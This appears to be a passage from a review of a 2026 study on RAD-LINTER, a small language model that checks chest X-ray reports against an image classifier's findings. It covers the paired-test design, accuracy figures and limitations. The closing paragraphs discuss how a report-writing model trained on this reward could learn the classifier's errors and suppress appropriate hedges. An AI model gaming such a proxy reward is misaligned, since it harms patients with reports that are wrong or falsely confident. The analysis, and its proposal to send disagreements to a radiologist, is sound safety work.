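In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) instead split the work between two models. An image classifier scores a chest X-ray for nine findings, and RAD-LINTER, a small language model, checks whether the report agrees with the scores. In an earlier version of their test, models could do well by reading the report alone, so the team paired each of two reports with each of two sets of scores. Each report and each set of scores then appeared in one consistent pair and one inconsistent pair, and a checker that ignores either input can get only half the pairs right.

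RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that looks for keywords and negations. On a second set, which included reports that two automatic methods labelled differently, the figures were 93.4% and 75.3%. Most of RAD-LINTER's advantage came from interpreting wording, since it and the keyword program were about equally good at catching findings that the report denied or left out.

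These figures measure agreement with the classifier, not the detection of real errors. The scores came from other patients' X-rays, and a program generated the correct answers. Three-quarters of the main test concerned an enlarged heart or atelectasis, and none concerned pneumothorax. RAD-LINTER also flags a hedge as an inconsistency when the classifier's score is high, so using it as a reward would discourage a model from writing "possible effusion" even where a radiologist would write it.

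A model trained to score well on RAD-LINTER would learn the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses small pneumothoraces, a report that correctly mentions one loses reward. It would be safer to use the classifier to check the reference report. When a model reports a nodule that the reference lacks but the classifier scores highly, the training program could withhold the penalty and send the case to a radiologist.
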